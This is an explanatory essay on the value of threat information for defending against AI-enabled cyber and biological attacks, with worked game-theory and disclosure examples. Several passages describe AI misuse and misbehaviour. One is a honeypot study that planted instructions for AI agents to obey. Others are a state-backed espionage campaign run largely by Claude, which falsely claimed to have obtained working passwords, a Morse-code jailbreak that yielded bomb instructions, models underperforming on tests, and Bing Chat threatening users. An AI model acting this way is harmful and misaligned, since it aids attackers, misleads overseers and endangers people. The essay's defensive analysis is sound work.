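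The NCSC's Early Warning service does for networks roughly what sewage tests do for cities. Organisations register their internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC alerts them when these appear in data about malicious activity. At the time of the agency's 2025 review, 13,178 organisations had enrolled and the service had sent 316,343 alerts, according to HSToday. Enrolment has since risen 52%, which implies about 20,000 members.

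In its 2026 review, the NCSC also reports matching and sending over 50 million events in 12 months, as techUK notes. That would be about seven a day for each member, so an "event" is presumably much smaller than an "alert". ITPro reports that the service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins, a number equal to more than 40% of the membership. These figures don't measure how many notices were right or how many led somebody to remove an intruder. The service can match only traces that somebody has already recorded, and threat feeds miss a great deal, so a member that receives no notice may still have an intruder.

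Detection provides evidence much faster in cyber security than in biology. If a perfect pathogen network ran for ten years and found no engineered epidemic, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above about 26%, while the experts' estimates are around 0.3%. Ruling out anything above 1% would take about 300 years without a detection. Attacks on computers happen every day, so sensors can show within weeks which flaws attackers have started to use, and the scores that predict exploitation rely on such data. A planner should therefore value a pathogen network almost entirely for the faster response, while the evidence from a cyber sensor can also help justify its cost.

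The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* reports that the British government announced £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre alongside the £60 million for Cyber Shield. Cyber Shield is a five-year programme to build automated defences on a national scale. The NCSC will provide the core platform and the data, and companies will build the defensive tools. If it works, a signal at one organisation could trigger protection at others without waiting for each of them to read an emailed warning. Judging by its name, the vulnerability centre will look for weak systems before anyone attacks them, rather than warn of attacks.

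### Decoys that attract AI agents

A *honeypot* is a decoy computer that defenders put online to record what attackers do. Honest users have no reason to log in to it, so attacks make up a large share of the activity there, which largely solves the false-alarm problem. If 30% of contacts were hostile, the detector described above, with its 99% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, would be right in 98% of its alarms instead of 9%.

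In *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research used a decoy to find out how many attackers were AI agents. They hid instructions in the decoy's text that a language model might obey but a person or a simple program would ignore. They also measured response times, because a model answers much faster than a person can type. In about three months the decoy recorded more than 8 million attack attempts, of which only eight appeared to come from AI agents. A single test that wrongly flagged 1% of attempts would have produced about 80,000 false alarms, so they needed more than one signal.

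The result is evidence that AI agents were rare among attackers in 2024, but it doesn't show how common they have been since the NCSC noticed a rise in attacks in September 2026. The agents that the NCSC described mostly try default or leaked passwords, so a decoy with a default password should attract them easily. A few hundred decoys across different sectors would give a better count of these attacks than victims' reports do, until attackers train their agents to recognise decoys and ignore planted instructions.

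### What AI developers can see

A company that runs its own AI model can watch for misuse as it happens, often before the victim knows about it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code. Over the next ten days it investigated, closed the accounts involved, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each operation.

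This detection had both benefits. Closing the accounts interrupted the attackers, whoever they were. Other defenders learned from the public report that AI could already do most of the work of an espionage operation, six months after the NCSC had rated fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027. They also learned of a weakness, which was that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, that they could search for in their own networks. A hospital could have used such details to check whether it was a victim.

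A case in Australia shows how late detection delays the response. A portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI knew of the access in August, and it was reported in September. An alarm in June would have given the portal's operators up to three months more to close the hole and check what had happened to patients' records. Better monitoring could have shortened only the delay before August. A fixed deadline for telling the affected organisation would do more than extra monitoring to shorten the delay between knowing and reporting.

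Developers can't monitor models that run on other people's computers. Some of the attackers that the NCSC described in the autumn used such models. Others used resold access, which makes it harder to tell who is behind an account. As open-weight models catch up with today's leading ones, a growing share of misuse will be visible only to the organisations under attack.

### When detection is a poor buy

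Some attacks do their harm before anyone can act on an alarm. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into the simulated network Zero Energy, and 5 hours 18 minutes in one run. If a warning service detected such an attack at once but sent messages only once a day, the message would arrive before the end of the 15.4-hour attack 64% of the time and the faster one 22% of the time. Even when it arrived in time, the organisation would have to respond immediately. For attacks at this speed, automatically isolating an infected machine is far more useful than a daily bulletin, and keeping the machine off the internet is better still.

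Outbreaks allow more time, but the same problem arises. If a laboratory finds a pathogen when 0.01% of people have caught it, and infections keep doubling every four days, everyone would be infected after about 53 days. Real outbreaks slow down before that point, but a new vaccine that takes 100 days, the international target, would still arrive too late. If masks, tests and other general measures slowed the doubling time to eight days, the same growth would take 106 days. Early detection therefore helps a country little unless it also has broad measures that work immediately.

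False alarms do the most damage where few people are available to check them. If a security team can investigate only 300 of the 1,098 alarms above, about 27 of those will be real, so it will stop about 27 of the 100 threats. A detector that catches only 70% of threats but has a false-alarm rate of 0.2% gives about 270 alarms. The team can check them all and stop 70 threats. A buyer who compared the detectors only by the share of threats they catch would choose the wrong one for this team.

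Staffing can matter more than either detector. A team that works 40 of the week's 168 hours is away for about three quarters of alarms that come at random times. A hospital group with such a team would gain more from paying someone to be on call at night, with the authority to disconnect a server, than from spending the same money on a more sensitive alarm.

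## Can more information be worthless or harmful?

If nobody can respond to an alarm, the money spent on the detector is wasted. Some information is harmful, and even a planner who gets it for free ends up with larger losses than one who never had it. This usually happens because someone reacts to the information or to what the planner does with it.

### Why free information should never hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician.

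Someone who has seen a forecast can choose a different defence for each thing it might predict. Someone who hasn't must choose one defence for all cases. The first person is free to choose the same defence every time, so they can always do at least as well as the second. Writing p(s, x) for the probability that threat s comes and the forecast is x:

Σₓ minₐ Σₛ p(s, x) L(a, s) ≤ minₐ Σₓ Σₛ p(s, x) L(a, s)

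The left side is the expected loss with the forecast, and the right side is the expected loss without it. The two sides are equal if the same defence is best whatever the forecast, which is why the 55% accurate forecast was worth nothing.

The proof assumes that the threats are outside the decision-maker's control. That is true of a virus that spills over from bats, which behaves the same whether or not a ministry has ordered a vaccine, but it may not be true of an attacker, who could change plans after hearing of the order.

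Philosophers dispute how widely the theorem applies even when there is no attacker. Wheeler describes the standard reply to apparent exceptions, that they all involve a hidden cost of learning. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that there is a real exception for people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, as many officials do about engineered pandemics. This result depends on a disputed view of how such people should plan a series of choices.

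### An attacker who switches

Suppose that in the two-threat example a single group plans to release pathogen A or pathogen B. If the planner has bought the vaccine against the pathogen the group has chosen, the group notices and switches to the other with probability s. The group gains nothing by switching if the planner has chosen clean air, which works equally well against both.

The right vaccine now has an expected loss of 10 + 90s instead of 10. Buying the vaccine beats hardening only if the forecast probability of the threat, multiplied by the chance that the attacker won't switch (1 − s), is above the old threshold of two thirds. At s = 0.1, a forecast of A gives 86% × 0.9 = 77%, which still justifies the vaccine, but a forecast of B gives 73% × 0.9 = 65%, which doesn't.

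| Chance that the attacker switches (s) | Best response to the 80% forecast | Value of the 80% forecast | Value of knowing the attacker's original plan for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tailor to whichever threat the team forecasts | 12 | 30 |
| 0.05 | Tailor to whichever threat the team forecasts | 8.4 | 25.5 |
| 0.1 | Tailor to A, or harden if the forecast is B | 5.3 | 21 |
| 0.2 | Tailor to A, or harden if the forecast is B | 1.0 | 12 |
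| 2/9 (22%) | Harden either way | 0 | 10 |
| 1/3 | Harden either way | 0 | 0 |

When s is above 2/9, the forecast has no value but does no harm, as long as the planner accounts for switching and hardens. A planner who ignores switching and follows every forecast loses 28 + 72s, which is worse than hardening once s is above 1/6. At s = 0.3, that planner loses 49.6, which is 9.6 more than without the forecast.

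Hiding the defence helps. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies a defender who keeps changing which targets to guard and an attacker who glimpses part of the day's arrangement. In its computer experiments, the defender does better by planning for the leak. In the two-threat example, halving s from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 4.3 to the value of the forecast, slightly more than the 3.8 gained by raising its accuracy from 80% to 90%. But some defences, such as vaccinating a country's population, are almost impossible to hide.

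Accidents and natural outbreaks don't react in this way. A virus may evolve to escape a vaccine, but nobody is choosing a different virus because of what the ministry bought. So a forecast of a natural outbreak is worth more than an equally accurate forecast of a deliberate attack. When British banks introduced PINs, fraudsters switched to other kinds of card fraud, but nobody has measured s for people planning an AI-assisted biological attack.

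### When the attacker knows that the defender knows

In the switching example, the planner can at least ignore the forecast. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) describes games in which the mere presence of a well-informed adviser makes the defender worse off.

In one of them, an organisation is equally likely to have strong or weak defences, and the attacker can't tell which. An AI has this information and can publish proof of it, and its only goal is to help the defender. The table gives both sides' payoffs, and higher is better for each.

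| What the attacker does | Payoffs if the defences are strong | Payoffs if the defences are weak |
|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Launches a minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
| Stays away | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. With the AI, a strong defender can prove its strength, so the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker now assumes that any organisation that has published nothing is weak, and launches a major attack on it. A weak defender therefore gets −10, and the average payoff for defenders falls from 2 to −3.5.

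If the AI could bind itself in advance to publish nothing in either case, the defender would get 2 again. The promise has to be credible, because once the AI knows that the defender is strong, it has good reason to publish. Game theorists call this kind of binding *commitment*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of two drivers racing towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. One could win by putting on a blindfold, because the other would see that this driver can't choose the right moment to swerve.

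Private advice can also hurt its recipient. In a second game, the AI informs only the defender, whose payoff falls from 3 to 2. The attacker expects an informed defender and picks a different move, which lowers the defender's payoff by more than the information raises it.

Something similar could happen if a national agency tested hospitals' security and let each one publish its result. Hospitals that did well would publish, and attackers would learn to try the others. Hospitals could avoid this by agreeing before the tests not to publish, but the agreement would have to bind those that later did well. It would also remove a reason for weak hospitals to improve. In the game above, publication would be worthwhile only if about 85% of the weak defenders became strong, and proved it, before the attack.

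Mattsson and colleagues prove that such games exist, not that they are common. The first result depends heavily on the −10 payoff. If a major attack left a weak defender with a payoff of 1 or more, the AI's presence would do no harm on average.

They also prove a more general limit on public advice in a broad class of contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the advice always lets the defender work out the best strategy, an attacker who is at least as good at calculation can use it to work out the best attack. An adviser can avoid this limit by checking who is asking, as AI companies do when they give vetted customers early access to a model.

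It can also publish selectively. In another of their examples, there are four equally likely situations. In two, a defender who knows the situation wins whatever the attacker does, and in the other two, an attacker who knows it wins. Publishing the situation every time leaves the defender's average payoff at one half, the same as never publishing it. Publishing it only when it is one of the first two raises the average to three quarters.

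### What a published finding can give away

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an *information hazard* as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The obvious kind is data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An *attention hazard* can arise even when the information is already public. An attacker must search for a good method among countless options, so the better defenders get at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the attacker. Bostrom catalogues these possibilities and says he doesn't try to estimate how common or serious they are.

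Software flaws allow a rough calculation. Suppose that if a flaw stays secret, attackers find it by themselves with probability q, and then every user is exposed. If somebody publishes the flaw, attackers certainly know about it, but by then a share f of users has installed a fix. Publication reduces the expected number of exposed users if:

f > 1 − q

If attackers had a 30% chance of finding the flaw on their own, publishing it would help only if more than 70% of users installed the fix in time. Attackers already know about the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, so publishing those helps if anyone at all responds. When a flaw has no fix, almost no one can install one in time, so silence is better until there is one. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in April 2026 for withholding details of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, over 99% of which had no patch yet.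 Silence becomes less useful over time, as other people get models that can find the same flaws.

Evaluations raise the same problem. An attacker who reads AISI's results for Zero Energy learns that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The attacker probably gains little from this, because OpenAI advertises its models' abilities anyway. Evaluation methods are more sensitive than the results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes testing for dangerous capabilities from techniques that draw additional dangerous capabilities out of a model, and warns that the techniques could be sensitive to share.

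### How evaluators decide what to withhold

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project produced such a finding. Its researchers showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some got past the software that DNA sellers use to check orders. They held back publication until the sellers had patched the software. Then, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025), they spent weeks discussing with government agencies and biosecurity experts how to share the rest. The team had to judge the hazard without knowing how many of the proteins would be toxic, because nobody had made them in a laboratory.

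Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team sorted its data and code into tiers by potential hazard. Researchers who want the sensitive material apply through IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, and give their identity, employer and intended use. A committee of experts then decides whether to grant access.

Recent proposals for AI evaluations follow the same pattern. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests four levels of disclosure so that outsiders can check the evidence for a claim without learning how to misuse the model. At the second level, for example, researchers publish their work without attack details or dangerous prompts and record why they removed them. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that the structure of a risk model was often more useful to share than its exact numbers, because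 the numbers are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. They wanted the detailed scenarios to go to trusted technical bodies.

Developers also have selfish reasons to withhold information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on outside assessors who work within AI companies, cites a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which a company could remove security-sensitive or commercially sensitive material from a published assessment, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. But the company often has the best information about which findings are really sensitive.

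### What withholding costs

Secrecy also keeps information from defenders who need it. Suppose many planners face the two-threat choice. A forecast that only vetted planners see is worth 12 to each of them. If the forecasters publish it, attackers can guess which vaccine everyone will buy, which raises s from 0 to 0.1 and lowers the forecast's value to 5.3 for each planner. Publishing is still better overall unless the forecasters can reach at least 44% of the planners privately. If publishing raised s to 0.2, private sharing would be better if it reached at least 8% of them.

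Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, a tiny fraction of those at risk, but it reached further than that number suggests because companies such as Microsoft and Apple write software that many others use. Outsiders, however, had little evidence for judging the warning. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) accepts that the restricted release was in many respects the responsible disclosure that security researchers have long urged, but complains that the public saw only the model's successes. For instance, Anthropic reported that the model had turned flaws in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, compared with two for its previous flagship. A hospital deciding whether to replace its servers would also want to know how often the model failed.

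One partial remedy is to prove now that a finding exists and reveal it later. The public ledger that Coopersmith describes lists hashes for findings that Anthropic can't yet disclose. A *hash* is a short code computed from the text of a report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check that the two match.

Vagueness also makes research harder to reproduce. The journal *Science* rejected the Paraphrase Project's first paper because other researchers could not have reproduced the work from its description, according to The Tech.

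### Information that destroys shared insurance

Information can do harm even if no attacker sees it. Suppose one of two towns, each equally likely to be the victim, will suffer an attack costing £10 million. They can agree to split the bill and pay £5 million each. If somebody announces the victim before they sign, the safe town has no reason to sign. The total damage is the same, but the prospect of an early announcement leaves each town facing an even chance of losing £10 million instead of a certain loss of £5 million. Cautious towns would pay to delay the announcement until they had signed.

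Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, proved a result of this kind for people who trade claims on an uncertain future harvest, but added that the conclusion changes if people can use the news to produce something more useful. If the named town could cut the damage to £4 million, each town would face an even chance of losing £4 million or nothing, which is better than a certain loss of £5 million. If it could only cut the damage to £9 million, a cautious town might still prefer no forecast. *The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, finds a similar trade-off in an economy-wide model. Public information helps people protect themselves but weakens insurance markets, and under some conditions even free and precise information is undesirable.

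Hospitals that want to insure each other against attacks should sign the agreement before a national agency publishes a forecast of which of them will be hit. These results are theoretical, and how much they matter for AI threats depends on how much organisations would otherwise insure each other.

Hirshleifer also showed that private information can enrich its owner without making the community better off. A bank that learns it is next on a gang's list can harden its systems, but if the gang robs another bank instead, the country has gained nothing. A government should therefore be wary of valuing threat intelligence at the price individual firms will pay for it.

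### False alarms and false comfort

A false alarm does harm beyond the wasted response if it makes people less likely to act on later forecasts. Suppose a planner always follows the 80% accurate forecast, which is worth 12, and one false alarm makes them five percentage points less likely to follow later ones. The planner then loses 0.6 on average for every later forecast, or 6 over the next ten.

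Some of the best evidence comes from tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of warnings that were false was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, though the study controlled for several. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015) reported an experiment on road-salting decisions. Slightly fewer false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed advice, but giving them a probability of frost improved their decisions. This supports publishing probabilities for AI threats, although AI forecasts may stay unresolved for years, while tornado warnings prove right or wrong within the hour.

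False comfort is harder to study because nobody complains until the threat comes. The easy test described earlier seemed to be worth 2.2 to a planner who could pay 10 to prevent a loss of 100, and who dropped protection whenever a model failed it. If dangerous models in fact pass only 60% of the time, because they underperform or the testers use them badly, the planner's expected loss is 13.2, compared with 10 from protecting regardless, so the free test leaves the planner 3.2 worse off. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it calculates the benefit using the planner's own probabilities, which are wrong here.

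It is still unsettled whether ministries would cut defences after a reassuring AI test, but current tests are too weak to justify doing so. The *Singapore Consensus* concludes that they can't rule out a given harmful capability. It describes a model that gave bomb-making instructions when a user asked in Morse code, a flaw that testers discovered only after the model's release. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading AI conference, would let researchers keep sensitive evidence confidential, but evidence in the most restricted of its three tiers could not support a claim that a model is "below threshold". A planner can apply the same standard by keeping a defence in place unless an outsider has been able to check the reassuring result.

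## When should a planner learn first, and when act first?

A planner who already has a defence can keep it while somebody checks the evidence, but one who has yet to buy a defence may have no protection until the evidence arrives. In the two-threat example, the forecast has so far arrived immediately and always before the threat, but a real threat may arrive first.

The planner can learn first and keep the money until the forecast arrives, or act first and use the results to improve the next purchase. The planner can also do both at once, hardening now while finding out which vaccine to buy.

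### What waiting costs

Suppose the 80% accurate forecast takes some months to produce, and the pathogen has a 3% chance of arriving each month. If it arrives, a planner with no defence loses 100 and one who has hardened loses 40. Each month of waiting without a defence raises the expected loss by 1.8, which is 3% of the 60 that hardening would save. The forecast is worth 12, so waiting for it is worthwhile if it takes less than about 6.7 months.

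That is slightly too generous, because a planner who meets the pathogen while waiting never gets to use the forecast. If c is the chance that the pathogen comes before the forecast, the expected loss from waiting is:

100c + 28(1 − c) = 28 + 72c

This is below the 40 from hardening only if c is less than one sixth. At 3% a month, the chance reaches one sixth after six months. At 1% a month it takes 18 months, and at 10% it takes less than two.

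The next table compares the orders at 3% a month. The last column assumes that the planner can still afford a vaccine when the forecast arrives, for instance because they rented the air filters instead of buying them.

| Months until the forecast | Learn first, with no defence | Harden now, with no money left for a vaccine | Harden now, then switch to the vaccine that the forecast points to |
|---|---|---|---|
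| 0 | 28 | 40 | 28 |
| 3 | 34.3 | 40 | 29.0 |
| 6 | 40.0 | 40 | 30.0 |
| 12 | 50.0 | 40 | 31.7 |

Hardening first removes five sixths of the loss from waiting for a forecast. A planner with no defence initially loses about 2.2 for each month of delay, while a hardened planner who can still switch loses about 0.4. But if hardening has used up the budget, the forecast is worth nothing, however soon it comes.

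With enough new money, the planner can keep the clean air and add a vaccine. Choosing the wrong vaccine then leads to a loss of 40 instead of 100, and following the forecast gives an expected loss of 16. Adding the vaccine against A straight away gives an expected loss of 22, so the forecast is worth only 6. But it is worth waiting up to about nine months for the forecast, instead of six, because the clean air limits the loss in the meantime.

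The same method shows when to stop improving a forecast. If the team could raise the forecast's accuracy from 80% to 90% with more time, an unprotected planner should give the team less than four extra months.

### Surveying land before protecting it

Conservationists have a similar problem. While biologists find out which land matters most, farmers and builders clear some of it. Grantham, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Delaying conservation actions for improved knowledge*, tested how long to keep surveying, using a South African atlas of proteas, a family of flowering plants. The atlas covers 40,000 plots and 381 species, according to *Conserve now or wait for the data?* (2009), a blog post about the study.

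The simulations began with no information about the plants. Over 20 years, knowledge improved each year while habitat disappeared. Surveying for more than two years rarely led to better decisions about what to protect. If surveying delayed protection too long, using a ready-made habitat map without any survey could give better results.

Early surveys probably revealed most of what could change a decision, while clearance kept removing options. But the team could calculate the best stopping point only because it had the finished atlas. Nobody has such an atlas of AI threats, so a planner can use the team's reasoning but not its two-year figure.

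How long a planner should spend learning before acting depends on how fast the losses come. The Wildlife Society's *when learning ends and action begins* describes a model tested on koalas and on the northern abalone, a sea snail. Researchers needed to spend less time learning when threats were high, and could spend more when habitat disappeared slowly. In *Timing of Protection of Critical Habitat Matters*, Martin, Camaclang and colleagues (2017) calculate a date by which protection of the abalone must begin to avoid an unacceptable risk of extinction, even if biologists are still uncertain.

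Delay is sometimes the better choice. *Waiting can be an optimal conservation strategy, even in a crisis discipline* examines the conservation of forest birds in South Australia and Paraguay. It finds that, in both places, waiting a substantial time before spending achieved more for the birds, and sooner, than spending everything at the start, because interest, learning or staff training increased what the money could achieve. Similarly, a hospital group with nobody able to run a new security system could reasonably train people before buying it.

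Temporary protection can also use up the money needed for a lasting solution. *Large-Scale Range Collapse of Hawaiian Forest Birds under Climate Change* warns that this can happen with measures that buy time for endangered birds, and that these measures cost more the longer the solution takes. A ministry could face the same problem if it rents air filters year after year while its vaccine programme waits for funds.

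### Learning from the response itself

In an outbreak, much of the useful information comes from watching what happens after the response begins. *Adaptive management* means deciding in advance what to measure during the response and how the results will change it. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (Shea, Tildesley and colleagues, 2014) applies this approach to foot-and-mouth disease. The 2001 outbreak cost Britain about £8 billion and led to the culling of around 7 million animals.

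They compared four culling policies under three possible patterns of spread between farms, counting only the cost of the animals lost. Of the two policies that matter most, the milder one culls animals on infected farms and on farms exposed to them, and the harsher one also culls those on every neighbouring farm. If the disease spreads only locally, the milder policy costs £55 million and the harsher one £82 million. If it spreads as it did in 2001, the milder policy costs £1,901 million and the harsher one £1,162 million.

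If the three patterns are equally likely, the best fixed policy is the harsher one, which costs an average of £541 million. Knowing the pattern beforehand would cut the average to about £480 million, so perfect information is worth £61 million. Shea and colleagues then let officials change policy once, after a month, and assumed that the first month would reveal the pattern. The best plan then starts with the milder cull and saves about £20 million, a third of the value of perfect information.

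So a planner who expects to learn soon may choose a different first step from one who doesn't. In this case, that is the step that keeps more options open, since officials can widen a cull but can't bring back a herd. The gain from changing course later nearly disappears if officials begin by giving the 2001 pattern a 50% chance. Perfect information is then worth £46 million, but a change after a month recovers only £0.8 million of it, so almost all the value comes from knowing before the first month.

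In Malawi's 2010 measles epidemic, officials first vaccinated children up to age five, then extended the campaign to age 15 in eight districts because older people were also falling ill. Shea and colleagues found that if officials can correct the age range within about 90 days, they should begin with the under-fives, the smallest and fastest campaign. If correcting it takes longer, they should begin with children up to age ten. Knowing the ages at risk helped most when teams could give about 35,000 doses a day. Slower teams could not have finished a broad campaign in time, even if they had known it was the right one.

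Planners can learn some things only by acting. *Anticipating future learning affects current control decisions* points out that officials can't monitor how well a vaccine works in an outbreak without giving it to people. Similarly, a hospital can learn how often an automatic system would disconnect a healthy machine by trying it on one ward. But a ministry preparing for a single engineered pandemic can't test its response this way beforehand, and has to learn during the outbreak.

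### How much time does AI leave?

Information about AI goes out of date quickly because the technology is progressing rapidly. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative systems appear in the late 2020s. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, models tested a year ago could handle tasks only a tenth as long as today's models can.

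A forecast's value depends on how accurate it is when the threat arrives. Suppose the two-threat planner orders a vaccine on an 80% accurate forecast, but attackers' tools change so much before the vaccine is ready that the forecast is right only 70% of the time. Following the forecast then gives an expected loss of 37, which is only 3 lower than hardening. The advantage would have been 12 if the forecast had stayed 80% accurate. Clean air loses much less of its value when attackers' tools change.

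Progress also limits the time to prepare, because AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading ones by only four to six months. That lag is counted from the leading model's release, not from when planners read about it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, when only one to three months of the lag remained.

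Few defences can be put in place in that time, and new laws are especially slow. A Brazilian AI bill from 2023 passed the senate in December 2024 but was still not law two months later, and a Canadian bill from 2022 had failed (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*).

| Work | Time it takes | Finished within four to six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Installing one urgent fix | Hours or days | Yes |
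| Fixing half of all open flaws, at the median company's pace | About 4 months | Only just |
| Building a harder test of AI hacking, such as Zero Energy | 5 months | Perhaps |
| Replacing a hospital group's old equipment, in the earlier example | 9 months | No |
| Passing a law | Often over a year | No |

Waiting for a test result can use up the whole lag before anyone starts work on a defence. In the one to three months that remained after AISI's announcement, the median company would fix between 16% and 40% of its open flaws. Planners therefore have to begin the slower jobs before the evidence is in, which is easier to justify for broad measures than for tailored ones. Giving testers earlier access would help a little. The US executive order asks developers to hand over models up to 30 days before release, so defenders would gain about a month if the testers shared their findings.

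The lag is only a rough guide to how much time defenders have. They may have longer if attackers take months to adopt an open model, or less if attackers use a closed model through resold accounts. In biology, attackers also need materials and laboratory skill, so the threat takes longer to develop after a model's release.

### Should AI developers learn first?

Companies that build AI face a similar choice about whether to pause for safety research before building stronger models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building better models. In Gan's scenario, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% risk that humans irreversibly lose control in that time.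 The 75% figure and several others come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and Gan treats them as judgements rather than estimates.

The value of pausing for a month is:

Value = (knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead) − danger of running the present model for another month

Learning first is best at the start, because the danger still ahead is large and the present model is fairly safe, with a risk of about 0.2% a month. A year's pause at that point, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If the company gives safety research only its usual share of computing power during a pause, pausing stops being worthwhile at about month 16, when the present model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

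Waiting before the pause is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings also lose their value as models change. If productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best time to start the pause moves to about month nine. The risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, so even in this case pausing too early adds little risk.

Gan's company and the two-threat planner reach different answers mainly because they face different levels of danger while they learn: 0.2% a month for the company and 3% for the planner with no defence. By the same reasoning, a health ministry that accepts the experts' median of 0.3% a year for a large human-caused epidemic can reasonably study for a year before acting, as long as it expects the risk to stay low during that year. A hospital group under attack every week faces too much danger to wait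 that long.

Gan also estimates the value of knowing more about how productive safety research is. Suppose a regulator promises that the monthly danger will stay below a set limit and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. If safety research might be less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can guarantee both promises. If the regulator knows that productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level, one policy can, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years' AI services. If it knows that productivity is at least 100% of that level, the loss is 4.1%. Nobody has measured this productivity. The model also assumes that the company obeys the rules, and it replaces rival companies with a fixed deadline.

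### Is thin evidence a reason to wait?

Governments have debated whether to learn or act first under the name of the *evidence dilemma*. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities advance suddenly. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, adds that acting too early can entrench interventions that don't work.

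Casper and colleagues think demanding proof makes the proof harder to get. Companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on the causes. A good record can also mislead, as it did before the 1986 Challenger disaster, which followed nine successful launches of that shuttle. Industries have also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

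Their solution depends on whether a rule is *substantive*, limiting what developers may do, or a *process* rule, governing how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce evidence. They list 15 such policies, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, Britain, Canada and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI.

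On the other side, the investor Martin Casado wants no new kind of regulation until people understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a California AI safety bill, said that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casado's firm invests in technology companies, so he has an interest in the outcome, but early action can fix the wrong problem. In the foot-and-mouth study, the most drastic cull covered every farm within 3 kilometres of an infected one. If the disease spread only locally, this policy cost £260 million, almost five times as much as the milder cull.

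*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) agrees that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but says that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable where the harm would be severe. It puts off addressing other risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them, and expects safety research to advance quickly enough to foresee them. That expectation may be wrong, because AI progress has often surprised forecasters.

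The two sides are closer than they sound, and mostly dispute how much evidence should come before a costly, binding limit. In 2024 a group led by Rishi Bommasani wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues called the group's proposed milestones unworkably vague, and complained that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues later wrote in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should also help to generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to speed up that work.

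Casper and colleagues' case is strongest for cheap measures such as registration and incident reports. Independently assessing every advanced model would cost more, and a weak assessment could make a model seem safer than it is. Process rules also produce little evidence about the misuse of open-weight models. That evidence has to come from victims and decoys.

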